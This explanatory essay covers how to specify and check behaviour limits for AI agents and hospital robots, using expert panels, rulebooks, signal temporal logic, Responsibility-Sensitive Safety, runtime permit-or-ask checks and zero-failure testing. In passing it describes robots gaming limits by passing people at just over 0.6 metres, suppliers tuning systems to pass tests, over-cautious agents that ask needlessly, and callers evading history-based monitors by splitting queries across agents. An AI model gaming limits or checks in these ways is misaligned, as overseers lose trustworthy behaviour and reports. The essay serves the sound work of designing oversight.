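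A panel of doctors answers the same question. The credit for answer $k$ is

$$\text{credit}_k = \frac{n_k}{n_{\max}}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of panel members who chose it and $n_{\max}$ is the number who chose the most popular answer. If six of ten doctors choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0, these answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points. All other answers earn nothing.

Experienced doctors generally score higher on such tests than students do, which suggests that the tests measure something relevant. But in 2013 Matthew Lineberry, Clarence Kreiter and Georges Bordage showed that the scoring can reward noncommittal answers. In one data set, a candidate who chose the midpoint for every question would have outscored most of the real candidates. They also objected that panels can give credit to contradictory answers. If some doctors say a symptom makes a disease more likely and others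 say it makes it less likely, at least some of them are probably mistaken.

To turn the panel's answers into an envelope, the organiser must set a minimum number of votes for including an answer. If one vote is enough, a panel of ten has an 18% chance of including an answer that only 2% of all experts would give, and an 11% chance of missing one that 20% would give. With 20 panel members, the chance of missing the more common answer falls to about 1%, but the chance of including the rare one rises to 33%. Requiring two or more votes from a larger panel reduces both errors.

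The American military research agency DARPA applied a related idea to AI in its programme In the Moment. DARPA (2022) planned to give difficult scenarios to trusted people, then give an algorithm the same scenarios and see where its answers fell within the spread of theirs. The main test case was triage, deciding which casualties to treat first. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a further aim of scoring how closely an algorithm's priorities match a person's, which would help people decide how much to trust the algorithm.

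*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example with two defensible answers. A thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. A language model with no special instructions chose to treat the thief first because of the injuries. After the researchers told it to put more weight on what people morally deserve, it chose to treat the other person first.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff, most of whom were combat medics. The researchers first measured four of each participant's priorities:

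- how much weight they gave to a patient's blame for the situation
- how far they favoured patients from their own unit
- how much they protected themselves
- how readily they left current patients to search for others

Participants then saw decisions by AI systems whose priorities were similar to or different from their own, and by a baseline system. They trusted a system more if it decided as they did, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When forced to choose which system to delegate to, they picked the similar one over the baseline 85% of the time. The two results are compatible because a slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice.

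Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* reports that participants in a British trial of the same method learned only afterwards that the "medic" was an AI. This kept opinions about AI out of their answers, but such a trial can't show how willing medics would be to delegate to a system they know is software.

The American results show that medics prefer to delegate to software that shares their priorities, but not that those priorities are acceptable. A medic who favours soldiers from the same unit may prefer software that does the same, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. Some answers within the spread may therefore break the law, so an envelope based on expert answers still needs hard limits from another source.

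### Inferring limits from what people never do

People often follow rules that they would not think to write down. If porters never pass between a patient and the handrail, even when it would be quicker, there is probably a reason. In 2020 Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry published a method that looks for such gaps in recorded behaviour. For the corridor, it would work roughly like this:

1. Model what porters want, such as arriving quickly without sharp turns, and calculate how often they would take each path if nothing were forbidden.
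2. List possible limits, and discard any that a porter broke.
3. Calculate how much more probable each remaining limit would make the recorded trips.
4. Adopt the limit with the largest effect, then repeat the calculation until the next one would make little difference.

A limit makes the recorded trips more probable because it rules out others that the porters could have made. If a share $p$ of trips would break the limit when nothing was forbidden, and none of $n$ recorded trips did, the improvement is

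$$\frac{P(\text{trips} \mid \text{limit})}{P(\text{trips} \mid \text{no limit})} = \frac{1}{(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose the model predicts that 10% of trips will pass between a patient and the handrail, but none of the 50 recorded trips did. Adding a limit that forbids this makes the recorded trips about 194 times as probable. If the model had predicted only 1%, the ratio would be 1.7, which is very weak evidence of a limit.

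This method can forbid acceptable behaviour, because people avoid many things that are acceptable. Suppose the model also predicts that porters will back up in 10% of trips to let a bed pass, and none of them does. The ratio is again 194, so the method would forbid backing up with the same confidence. But the porters may avoid it only because walking backwards is awkward, which doesn't matter for a robot that drives equally well in both directions. Because the model in step 1 leaves out this dislike, the method would treat it as a prohibition. More recordings of the same porters would only increase confidence in the false limit.

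Mistakes by the porters cause the opposite error. If a porter looks at a phone and bumps into a patient, step 2 discards the rule against touching patients. Some versions of the method tolerate occasional violations, but then somebody has to decide how many to allow.

### Three envelopes for one corridor

Suppose the hospital tries all three methods for its mail robot. Its written rules forbid contact with people, coming within half a metre of them and stopping in doorways. It also asks 20 nurses which behaviours they would accept, and requires a majority. Finally, it infers limits from 50 recorded trips by porters. The results might look like this:

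| Behaviour | Written rules | Nurses who accept it | Limits from porters' trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide route | Accept | 19 of 20 | Accept |
| Straight route, patient has to stop | Accept | 2 of 20 | Reject |
| Stop-and-wait route, briefly blocks a doorway | Reject | 13 of 20 | Accept |
| Backing up to let a bed pass | Accept | 17 of 20 | Reject |
| Passing a nurse at 0.3 metres | Reject | 4 of 20 | Accept |

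The straight route satisfies the rules only because the patient moved out of the way, which kept the distance above half a metre. The porters never made a patient do this, so their trips show a rule that the hospital forgot to write down. Porters squeeze past nurses they know, but most of the nurses would not accept this from a machine. A majority favoured the stop-and-wait route, but the nurses who use that doorway may object to it.

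The hospital would do better to give each method a different job than to accept only what all three accept, which would leave just the wide route. With only that route, the robot would have no acceptable way through if a bed blocked the right side of the corridor. Written rules can set the hard limits, and the nurses' verdicts can set the minimum standard. Recordings of porters can suggest further limits, which people then confirm or reject. The nurses would probably keep the rule against making patients stop and drop the one against backing up.

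### More confidence for more serious actions

An agent often can't be sure whether an action is inside the envelope. Armesto and Kolb deal with this through delegation envelopes, which are sets of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action has to meet four conditions. It must fit the task, rest on permitted evidence, follow a permitted method and be within the agent's authority. The agent may act if it is confident enough that all four hold:

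$$D = \{a : P(\text{all four conditions hold for } a) \ge \alpha(R(a))\}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the severity of the action, and the required confidence $\alpha$ never falls as severity rises. A reversible change to a document's format may need little confidence, while a legal commitment may need a great deal.

In the main example, an agent has to rebook an employee's flight because a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must use airline data less than 15 minutes old. If the new fare is close to the cap, it asks first. If the trip is international, it passes the decision to a person.

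Requiring all four conditions to hold is stricter than it may seem. If an agent is 97% sure of each and the conditions are independent, it is only 88.5% sure of all four. The approach also depends on the agent's confidence being accurate. An agent that claims 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time will act alone far too often. Armesto and Kolb, executives at a company that develops such software, present a framework and a plan for testing it but report no experiment.

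They also leave open how to choose $\alpha$. Decision theory offers one answer, which is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let $L$ be the cost of wrongly accepting an action and $B$ the cost of wrongly rejecting one. If the action is acceptable with probability $p$, taking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$ and rejecting it has an expected cost of $pB$. The agent should therefore act when

$$p \ge \frac{L}{L+B}$$

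Suppose a mail robot has to decide whether a gap beside a patient is wide enough to pass through. If hitting the patient would be 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the robot needs to be 99% sure that the gap is wide enough. For a crash cart on its way to a cardiac arrest, waiting needlessly could be as bad as a collision, and then being 50% sure would be enough. The right threshold depends on both the severity of a collision and the harm from waiting.

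Wrong rejections are easy to underestimate because each one usually does little harm. But a robot that stops without reason 40 times a day will annoy the staff, who may stop using it. Armesto and Kolb call an agent that refers every decision to a person "safe but unusable". They recommend measuring both how often agents take unauthorised actions without asking and how often they ask when they didn't need to, since an agent can easily improve either figure by worsening the other.

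A hard limit doesn't fit neatly into this calculation. If no benefit could justify a violation, $L$ is infinite and the robot can act only when it is 100% sure. Real sensors never allow that certainty, so the robot would never move. In practice, engineers set a tolerated failure rate. Sifakis gives a figure of about $10^{-8}$ per hour for safety-critical systems, or one failure in roughly 11,000 years of continuous operation. The hospital would still treat any collision that happened as unacceptable, but it would have to say in advance how small the risk must be.

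### The reasonable person and the Model Spec

Courts have long judged conduct that nobody could fully specify in advance. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) explains that American law distinguishes rules from standards. A speed limit of 25 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving too fast in bad weather is a standard because its meaning depends on the circumstances. Rules are easier to apply, but standards can cover cases that no legislator foresaw.

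The reasonable person is the best-known standard. In a negligence case, the court asks whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution that the defendant neglected. In an 1837 English case, a man built a haystack near his neighbour's property and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. When it did, the court rejected his defence that he had used his own best judgement. The standard also differs from average behaviour. Many drivers occasionally text at the wheel, but Rane notes that a reasonable person would not.

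An envelope based on recordings of ordinary porters would miss this distinction, because whatever porters commonly do would count as acceptable. A panel of experts is closer to the legal standard, but only if the organiser asks what a porter should do rather than what the experts would do themselves.

Rane argues that the standard suits AI because courts can apply it without knowing what happens inside a model. A Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for false information from its chatbot, since customers could reasonably believe it. But because courts rule after an accident, developers get only rough guidance beforehand. A robot's abilities also differ from a person's, so comparing it with a careful porter may be too lenient if it can see in all directions at once.

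OpenAI also combines fixed rules with judgement in its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

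The firm limits correspond to hard limits in an envelope, and the changeable defaults are somewhat like a context-dependent minimum standard. Another provision covers trajectories, because the model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly.

The Spec also limits the model's use of its own judgement. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually want as a decision the user has already made. Under the same principle, a hospital robot could warn a nurse that a delivery will block the corridor, but should then leave the choice to the nurse, unless the delivery would break a hard limit.

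Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This is a serious objection to any envelope that relies on judgement, because people already agree on the clear cases and need help with borderline ones. Mowshowitz also reports that users can now override the rule on controlling side effects, which they previously could not. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that OpenAI does not claim its models fully follow the Model Spec yet.

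### Who may set the limits

OpenAI writes the Spec, developers choose how to use the models within its boundaries, and users give instructions within the limits set by both. This hierarchy makes clear whose decision counts, but it gives the most important decisions to a company with interests of its own. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. OpenAI has asked the public for objections to the new version, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) supports AI that more people can "help shape", but the public can only advise.

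A hospital has similar conflicts of interest. A robot's supplier benefits from loose limits, while the hospital's lawyers may prefer strict ones even if they delay medicine. Armesto and Kolb stress that an authorised action is merely one that complies with the policy in force, so a harmful policy can authorise harmful actions. Asking experts doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose the experts. Nurses know the ward well, but a patient on crutches has more to lose from a collision.

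One solution is to let each group add hard limits but not remove another group's. As long as the set of possible actions stays the same, each new limit can only shrink the envelope, so patients could require the robot to keep more distance without letting the supplier weaken the nurses' rules. The staff could then set the minimum standard, since slow deliveries affect their work. But the groups' combined limits might leave the robot no acceptable way down a busy corridor, in which case the hospital should send a porter instead.

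## Checking behaviour against the envelope

Once the hospital has set its limits, it has to check whether the robot stays within them. A computer can do this if each limit is a rule that applies to a recorded trajectory.

### Turning a rule into a margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time. It has operators such as "always" and "eventually". The rule "always stay at least 0.6 metres from people" gives each run a margin:

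$$\text{margin} = \min_t \,\big(d(t) - 0.6\big)$$

Here $d(t)$ is the distance to the nearest person at time $t$. The margin is positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it broke the rule. The margin is the excess over a hard limit from the definition of the envelope, with the sign reversed.

Suppose the software records the distance five times in each of two runs:

| Run | Recorded distances (metres) | Smallest | Margin | Result |
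|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.70 | +0.10 | Pass |
| B | 2.4, 1.5, 0.9, 0.55, 1.6 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Fail |

Run B kept more distance on average, 1.39 metres against 1.14, but it fails because of a single moment.

*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains how to combine the margins of two rules. Rules joined by "and" get the smaller margin, and rules joined by "or" get the larger. The margin for an "eventually" rule comes from the best moment of the run instead of the worst. Suppose the robot must also come within 1 metre of the patient's bed at some point. If run A gets to 0.3 metres, its margin for that rule is 0.7, and its margin for both rules together is 0.1. If one rule were in metres and the other in seconds, the designers would have to decide how many seconds to treat as equal to one metre before combining the margins.

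Rules can also cover order and timing. *SafeMind* (2025), a safety test for household robots, includes the example of opening a pressure cooker before releasing the pressure, which is dangerous although both actions are normal.

The result depends on how the software measures distance. Trepella and colleagues measured from the edge of the robot to the edge of the person. If both have a radius of 0.3 metres, the 0.55-metre gap in run B is 1.15 metres from centre to centre, and a check based on centres would pass it. Infrequent readings can also miss a violation. If a robot and a nurse approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second and the software records their distance once a second, they could pass 0.5 metres apart while the two nearest readings both show 1.1 metres.

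### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

For cars, a distance limit has to allow for what the car in front might do as well as for speed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for this purpose. It turns the legal duty of reasonable care into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

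$$d_{\min} = \max\!\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers a bad case in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate $b_f$. The rear car first accelerates at up to $a$ for the whole response time and then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$.

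Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, $a$ is 2 metres per second squared, $b_r$ is 4 and $b_f$ is 8. During the response time, the rear car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs $22^2/8 = 60.5$ metres to stop. The front car stops in $20^2/16 = 25$ metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, and a car that follows at 50 metres is 6.5 metres too close.

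While the distance is safe, the rear car may accelerate or brake freely. When the distance becomes unsafe, the car must make what RSS calls the proper response, here braking at a rate of at least $b_r$ after the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_f$. The proof follows the car step by step from a safe distance and shows that whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response either restores a safe distance or stops the car without a collision.

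RSS aims to ensure only that the car never causes an accident, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't prevent another driver from swerving into it.

The guarantee also depends on the values chosen for braking. If regulators assume that the rear car can brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the safe distance in the example shrinks from 56.5 metres to about 26. If they assume that the front car could stop instantly, it grows to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, because cautious assumptions make the guarantee more reliable but can bring traffic to a standstill. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that human drivers departed from a safety-distance rule more often and more strongly than from speed limits. A self-driving car that strictly keeps its distance may therefore behave quite differently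 from the drivers around it.

RSS leaves comfort aside. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, notes that proper responses can be harsh.

### Rulebooks

Sometimes a car or robot can't follow all its rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) ranks the rules and measures how badly each trajectory breaks them. If an obstacle blocks the lane and the car can't stop in time, it may cross a double line, because avoiding a collision ranks higher.

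Suppose a bed rolls into the path of the hospital's robot, which has three options:

| Rule, most important first | Drive on | Swerve | Stop in a doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touch anyone | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Stay 0.6 metres from people | Broken by 0.6 metres | Broken by 0.1 metres | Kept |
| Never block a doorway | Kept | Kept | Broken for 8 seconds |

The comparison starts with the most important rule, and a lower rule matters only if the options tie on every rule above it. Driving on ranks last because it is the only option that involves contact. Stopping ranks above swerving because it keeps the second rule. If the hospital left the second and third rules unranked, the rulebook would not rank either swerving or stopping above the other. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because developers are then free to choose where the people who wrote the rules have no view.

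Unlike an envelope, a rulebook always allows a choice, even if every option is unacceptable. It therefore needs degrees of violation. If a speed rule records only whether the car exceeded 45 km/h, slowing down afterwards makes no difference to the score, but it does if the rule counts the seconds above the limit.

The order of the rules can be controversial. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car has to hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook prioritises avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault over avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. Depending on what the object is, this may do more harm than hitting the oncoming vehicle.

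Strict ranking is also awkward when outcomes are uncertain. If any reduction in the chance of a collision outweighs any delay, a car should crawl past every pedestrian. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to uncertain outcomes and gives an example where even slowing down is risky, because pedestrians may step into the road, thinking the car is letting them cross.

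### Do rulebooks agree with people?

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested a rulebook against human judgement. Experts ranked its 14 rules without seeing the test data. Then 65 experienced drivers watched pairs of simulated videos, in which a car handled the same traffic situation in two ways, and chose the more reasonable one. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs. The study used the Bradley-Terry model to determine which video the crowd preferred in each pair.

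The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, and it agreed with the crowd on 78.9% of the rest. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) later used the same data to test its own rulebook, which sorts rules into groups such as safety and road compliance.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook, on pairs it could rank | 78.9% |
| Chang and colleagues' rulebook | 80.9% |
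| Random forest, a model trained on the crowd's judgements | 82.3% |
| Median individual rater | 84.1% |

The rulebooks came fairly close to an individual rater, and most of their disagreements with the crowd were on pairs that people also disagreed about. With a small trained model deciding the pairs it could not rank, the first rulebook matched the crowd on 87% of the pairs where raters agreed most, but only 57% of the pairs where they were most evenly split.

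A model can agree with raters overall and still make serious mistakes. In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one option and another vehicle in the other. The random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, while the rulebook and 29 of 34 raters ranked hitting the vehicle as better. A developer could reasonably choose the rulebook for this reason, despite its lower score.

The rulebook's own mistakes came partly from badly chosen thresholds. It rated a lane change as better because it gave pedestrians beside the road more room, but the car was already far enough away without it, and none of the 14 raters preferred it. Strict ranking of the rules caused other mistakes. In one pair, the first option had the car stray slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and the second had it pass much too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook rated the close pass as better because staying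 on the correct side ranked higher, and all 14 raters again disagreed.

Small changes in a rule's wording also affect the results. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road, 69 verdicts changed and agreement fell by two percentage points. Agreement rose to 86% when they chose a separate order of rules for each traffic situation, but they seem to have chosen the orders using the same judgements they tested them on, so this figure may be too high.

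These studies tested which of two trajectories is better, not whether either is acceptable. The cars in the 2021 videos broke four rules on average, and only about 4% of the runs broke none. Helou and colleagues had picked situations that forced trade-offs, but treating all 14 rules as hard limits would have meant rejecting nearly every run, including some that most raters preferred.

### Permit, ask or stop

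A recording can be checked afterwards to find what went wrong, while a check during operation examines each action before the agent carries it out. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running AI agents, permits each proposed action, refuses it or asks a person. Each rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent tries to make a payment (the trigger) above a set amount (the condition), a rule could ask the user to confirm it (the response).

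The hospital's robot could work the same way. It is allowed to open its medicine drawer if a nurse has shown a badge. If the badge reader is broken, the robot calls the pharmacy. It refuses if a visitor tries to open the drawer.

The wording of a rule determines what happens when information is missing. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, distinguishes prohibitions from preconditions. Under the prohibition "Do not open the drawer if the medicine has been recalled", a robot can open the drawer if nobody has recorded the recall. Under the precondition "Open the drawer only if the pharmacy has confirmed the medicine", it keeps the drawer closed until the pharmacy confirms. Preconditions are therefore safer for granting permission, though they cause more needless refusals.

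The check should run outside the agent. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) warns that an agent that is only instructed to ask first can be misled into thinking the instruction doesn't apply. Separate software that intercepts the action does not depend on the agent's reading of the situation.

Such checks may even help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking forbidden actions raised the share of tasks that agents completed, because some of those actions would have caused changes the agents could not recover from.

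However, asking and stopping have drawbacks. Nurses who get 40 requests a day may start approving them without reading. Stopping is safe for a program that sends emails, but a robot that stops in a doorway can block a crash cart, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a collision. Designers have to check the fallback as carefully as the action it replaces.

### When the check itself needs judgement

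An STL check makes no arithmetic mistakes, but its result depends on the distances it receives. To apply "always stay 0.6 metres from people", the software has to recognise people. If a camera misses a patient lying under a blanket on a trolley, the robot could brush against the trolley and still get a large positive margin.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) would like simple, well-understood software to guard AI components whose workings nobody fully understands. They see a central difficulty with this, because a guard for a self-driving car also has to detect other vehicles, and it usually needs AI to do so.

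Rules about language have the same weakness. A program can easily check that an agent sends no email outside the hospital. Checking that it sends no confidential information is harder, because something has to decide what is confidential. If a language model decides, it can make the same errors as other automated judges, so the check is only as reliable as the model's judgment, even if the rule looks as exact as a distance limit.

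One remedy is to leave room for error. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the robot should keep a measured distance of at least 0.7 metres. This works for errors of known size but not for a person the sensor misses altogether.

Another option is to use two different detectors. Suppose each misses 1% of people. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same person only once in 10,000 cases. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, advises against assuming independence without evidence. If both detectors miss the same people, such as those under blankets, the joint failure rate could be as high as 1%, and the second detector would add nothing. A camera and a contact sensor are less likely to share a weakness than two cameras are, but the contact sensor reacts only after the robot has touched someone.

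### What violation-free tests show

Suppose the robot completes 300 test deliveries without a violation. Its true violation rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that remains plausible is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - (1-c)^{1/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials and $c$ the confidence level. For 300 trials and 95% confidence, the upper bound is 0.99%. If the robot broke a rule in 1% of deliveries, only about 5% of such test series would be free of violations.

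A convenient approximation at 95% confidence is $3/n$, known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 discussion of why seeing no events doesn't prove there is no risk.

Tests of this size provide little evidence about rare violations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a chatbot that gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving none on a well-known test of 313 prompts. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

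Sifakis gives a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour for safety-critical systems. To demonstrate that rate, the robot would have to run without failure for 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same objection to judging self-driving cars by miles driven, and add that any change to the driving software would restart the count.

The bound also has conditions that are easy to overlook:

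- The trials must be independent. Three hundred deliveries past the same two nurses may provide little more evidence than a few dozen varied ones.
- The trials must resemble real use. If a tenth of real deliveries happen at night and the hospital tested only by day, the overall violation rate could be almost 11%, because nothing is known about the night.
- The check must notice violations. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%.
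- The supplier must report every test series. A robot with a true rate of 1% has about an even chance of producing at least one clean series in 14 attempts.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) covers the related problem of developers adjusting a system beforehand so that it passes. The hospital could guard against this by choosing the test situations itself and keeping them secret.

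Whether violations are reported per step or per run also matters, because small risks at each step add up over a long job. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting both.

### Acceptable steps that add up to harm

Harmless answers can add up, just as short delays do. Suppose a hospital lets an agent answer harmless questions from outside. One caller asks how many patients on a certain ward are 67 years old, and the agent says two. The caller then asks how many of them arrived on Tuesday, and the agent says one. If the caller then asks how many of the Tuesday arrivals aged 67 have cancer, the answer is again only a number, but it reveals whether a patient whom a neighbour could identify has cancer.

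*ToolGate* (2026) defines a run as safe if every step is safe. This definition is enough when the harm violates a condition at a particular step, as a collision does. But the hospital has no such condition to check at the third answer unless it keeps track of the first two.

The usual remedy is to check each new action together with the record of everything before it. *AgentLTL* (2026) does this and responds according to how serious the violation is, from a logged warning to an immediate halt. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that its method never adds an action that would make a compliant record break the rules. But the guarantee covers only combinations that someone has written a rule against. It also fails if the caller spreads the questions over three agents that don't share a record.

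An agent can also reach a point where every further action breaks a rule. RSS provably avoids this on a single-lane road because its safe distance always leaves room to brake, but few other sets of rules have such a proof.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 steps carry very little risk, regulators could allow 100. The paper is mainly concerned with catastrophes that nobody could safely test for, and one advantage of its proposal is that people can count steps without understanding their effects. But length is a crude measure of danger. A robot can safely make thousands of identical deliveries, while the caller in the example needed only three questions. Repeated small extensions could also lead to very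 long sequences, unless each one required substantial new evidence.

### Situations the rules did not foresee

Rules often fail because the people who wrote them had a normal situation in mind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start with the rule that a driver who hits another car from behind is responsible, then refine it to cover the case where the front car rolled backwards down a hill.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds more such gaps in RSS. In some of them, changing conditions create danger even though every vehicle has followed the rules. In the earlier example, 56.5 metres was a safe distance on a dry road. If the rear car reaches a patch of ice where it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, while the front car is back on dry road, the safe distance rises to 238 metres. Requiring 238 metres everywhere would prevent this, but few people would want a car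 that always stayed that far back.

The paper proposes dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own proven limits. The car then has to recognise which region it is in, and it may not detect ice in time. Similarly, an agent could stop or ask for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar, but it may miss some unfamiliar situations because they look ordinary.

Wider testing can reveal missing rules. Helou and colleagues learned from the crowd's judgements that their rulebook needed rules about comfort and about giving way at crossings. Chang and colleagues chose 100 traffic situations to represent 3,232 possible combinations of two other vehicles and a pedestrian, and added 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. Every combination they left out differs from a chosen one in at most two of the listed features. But those features do not include, for example,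 a mattress on the road, and collision reports cover only past accidents.

Testing the robot alone is not enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many failures come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work correctly. For example, the robot may wait in front of a lift whose software holds the doors open for anything standing there, so nobody can use the lift even though both are following their rules.

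### Staying just inside a bad limit

If a supplier trains a robot to deliver quickly without coming within 0.6 metres of anyone, the robot will probably learn to pass people at full speed from 0.61 metres away, which may frighten patients without breaking the rule.

*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) shows why distance alone is a poor limit. People walked past a robot in a hallway and rated the encounter. One version of the robot steered itself and kept an average minimum distance of 0.99 metres. When a person steered it by remote control at 1.4 metres per second, the distance was similar (0.95 metres), but participants found the movement smoother and the encounter more comfortable. Jafari and colleagues conclude that comfort depends on smoothness and time to collision as well as distance.

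The hospital could therefore add a limit on time to collision, which is the distance to a person divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A robot 1 metre away would reach the person in 2 seconds at half a metre per second, but in half a second at 2 metres per second. A limit on smoothness would be harder to write, because the researchers don't yet know which features of the movement make it feel smooth.

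A robot rewarded for larger margins may take long detours or wait for the corridor to empty so that it stays as far from people as possible. A wider limit has a similar drawback, as the needless lane change in the driving study showed.

The hospital can at least use the recorded margins as a warning that a limit is badly drawn. If the robot passes someone at 0.60 to 0.62 metres in 60 of 100 runs, it has probably learned where the limit is. Nurses should then rate some of those runs without seeing the margins. If they find the runs unacceptable, the hospital should redraw the limit and repeat the check after the supplier has retrained the robot, because the robot may learn the new limit too.
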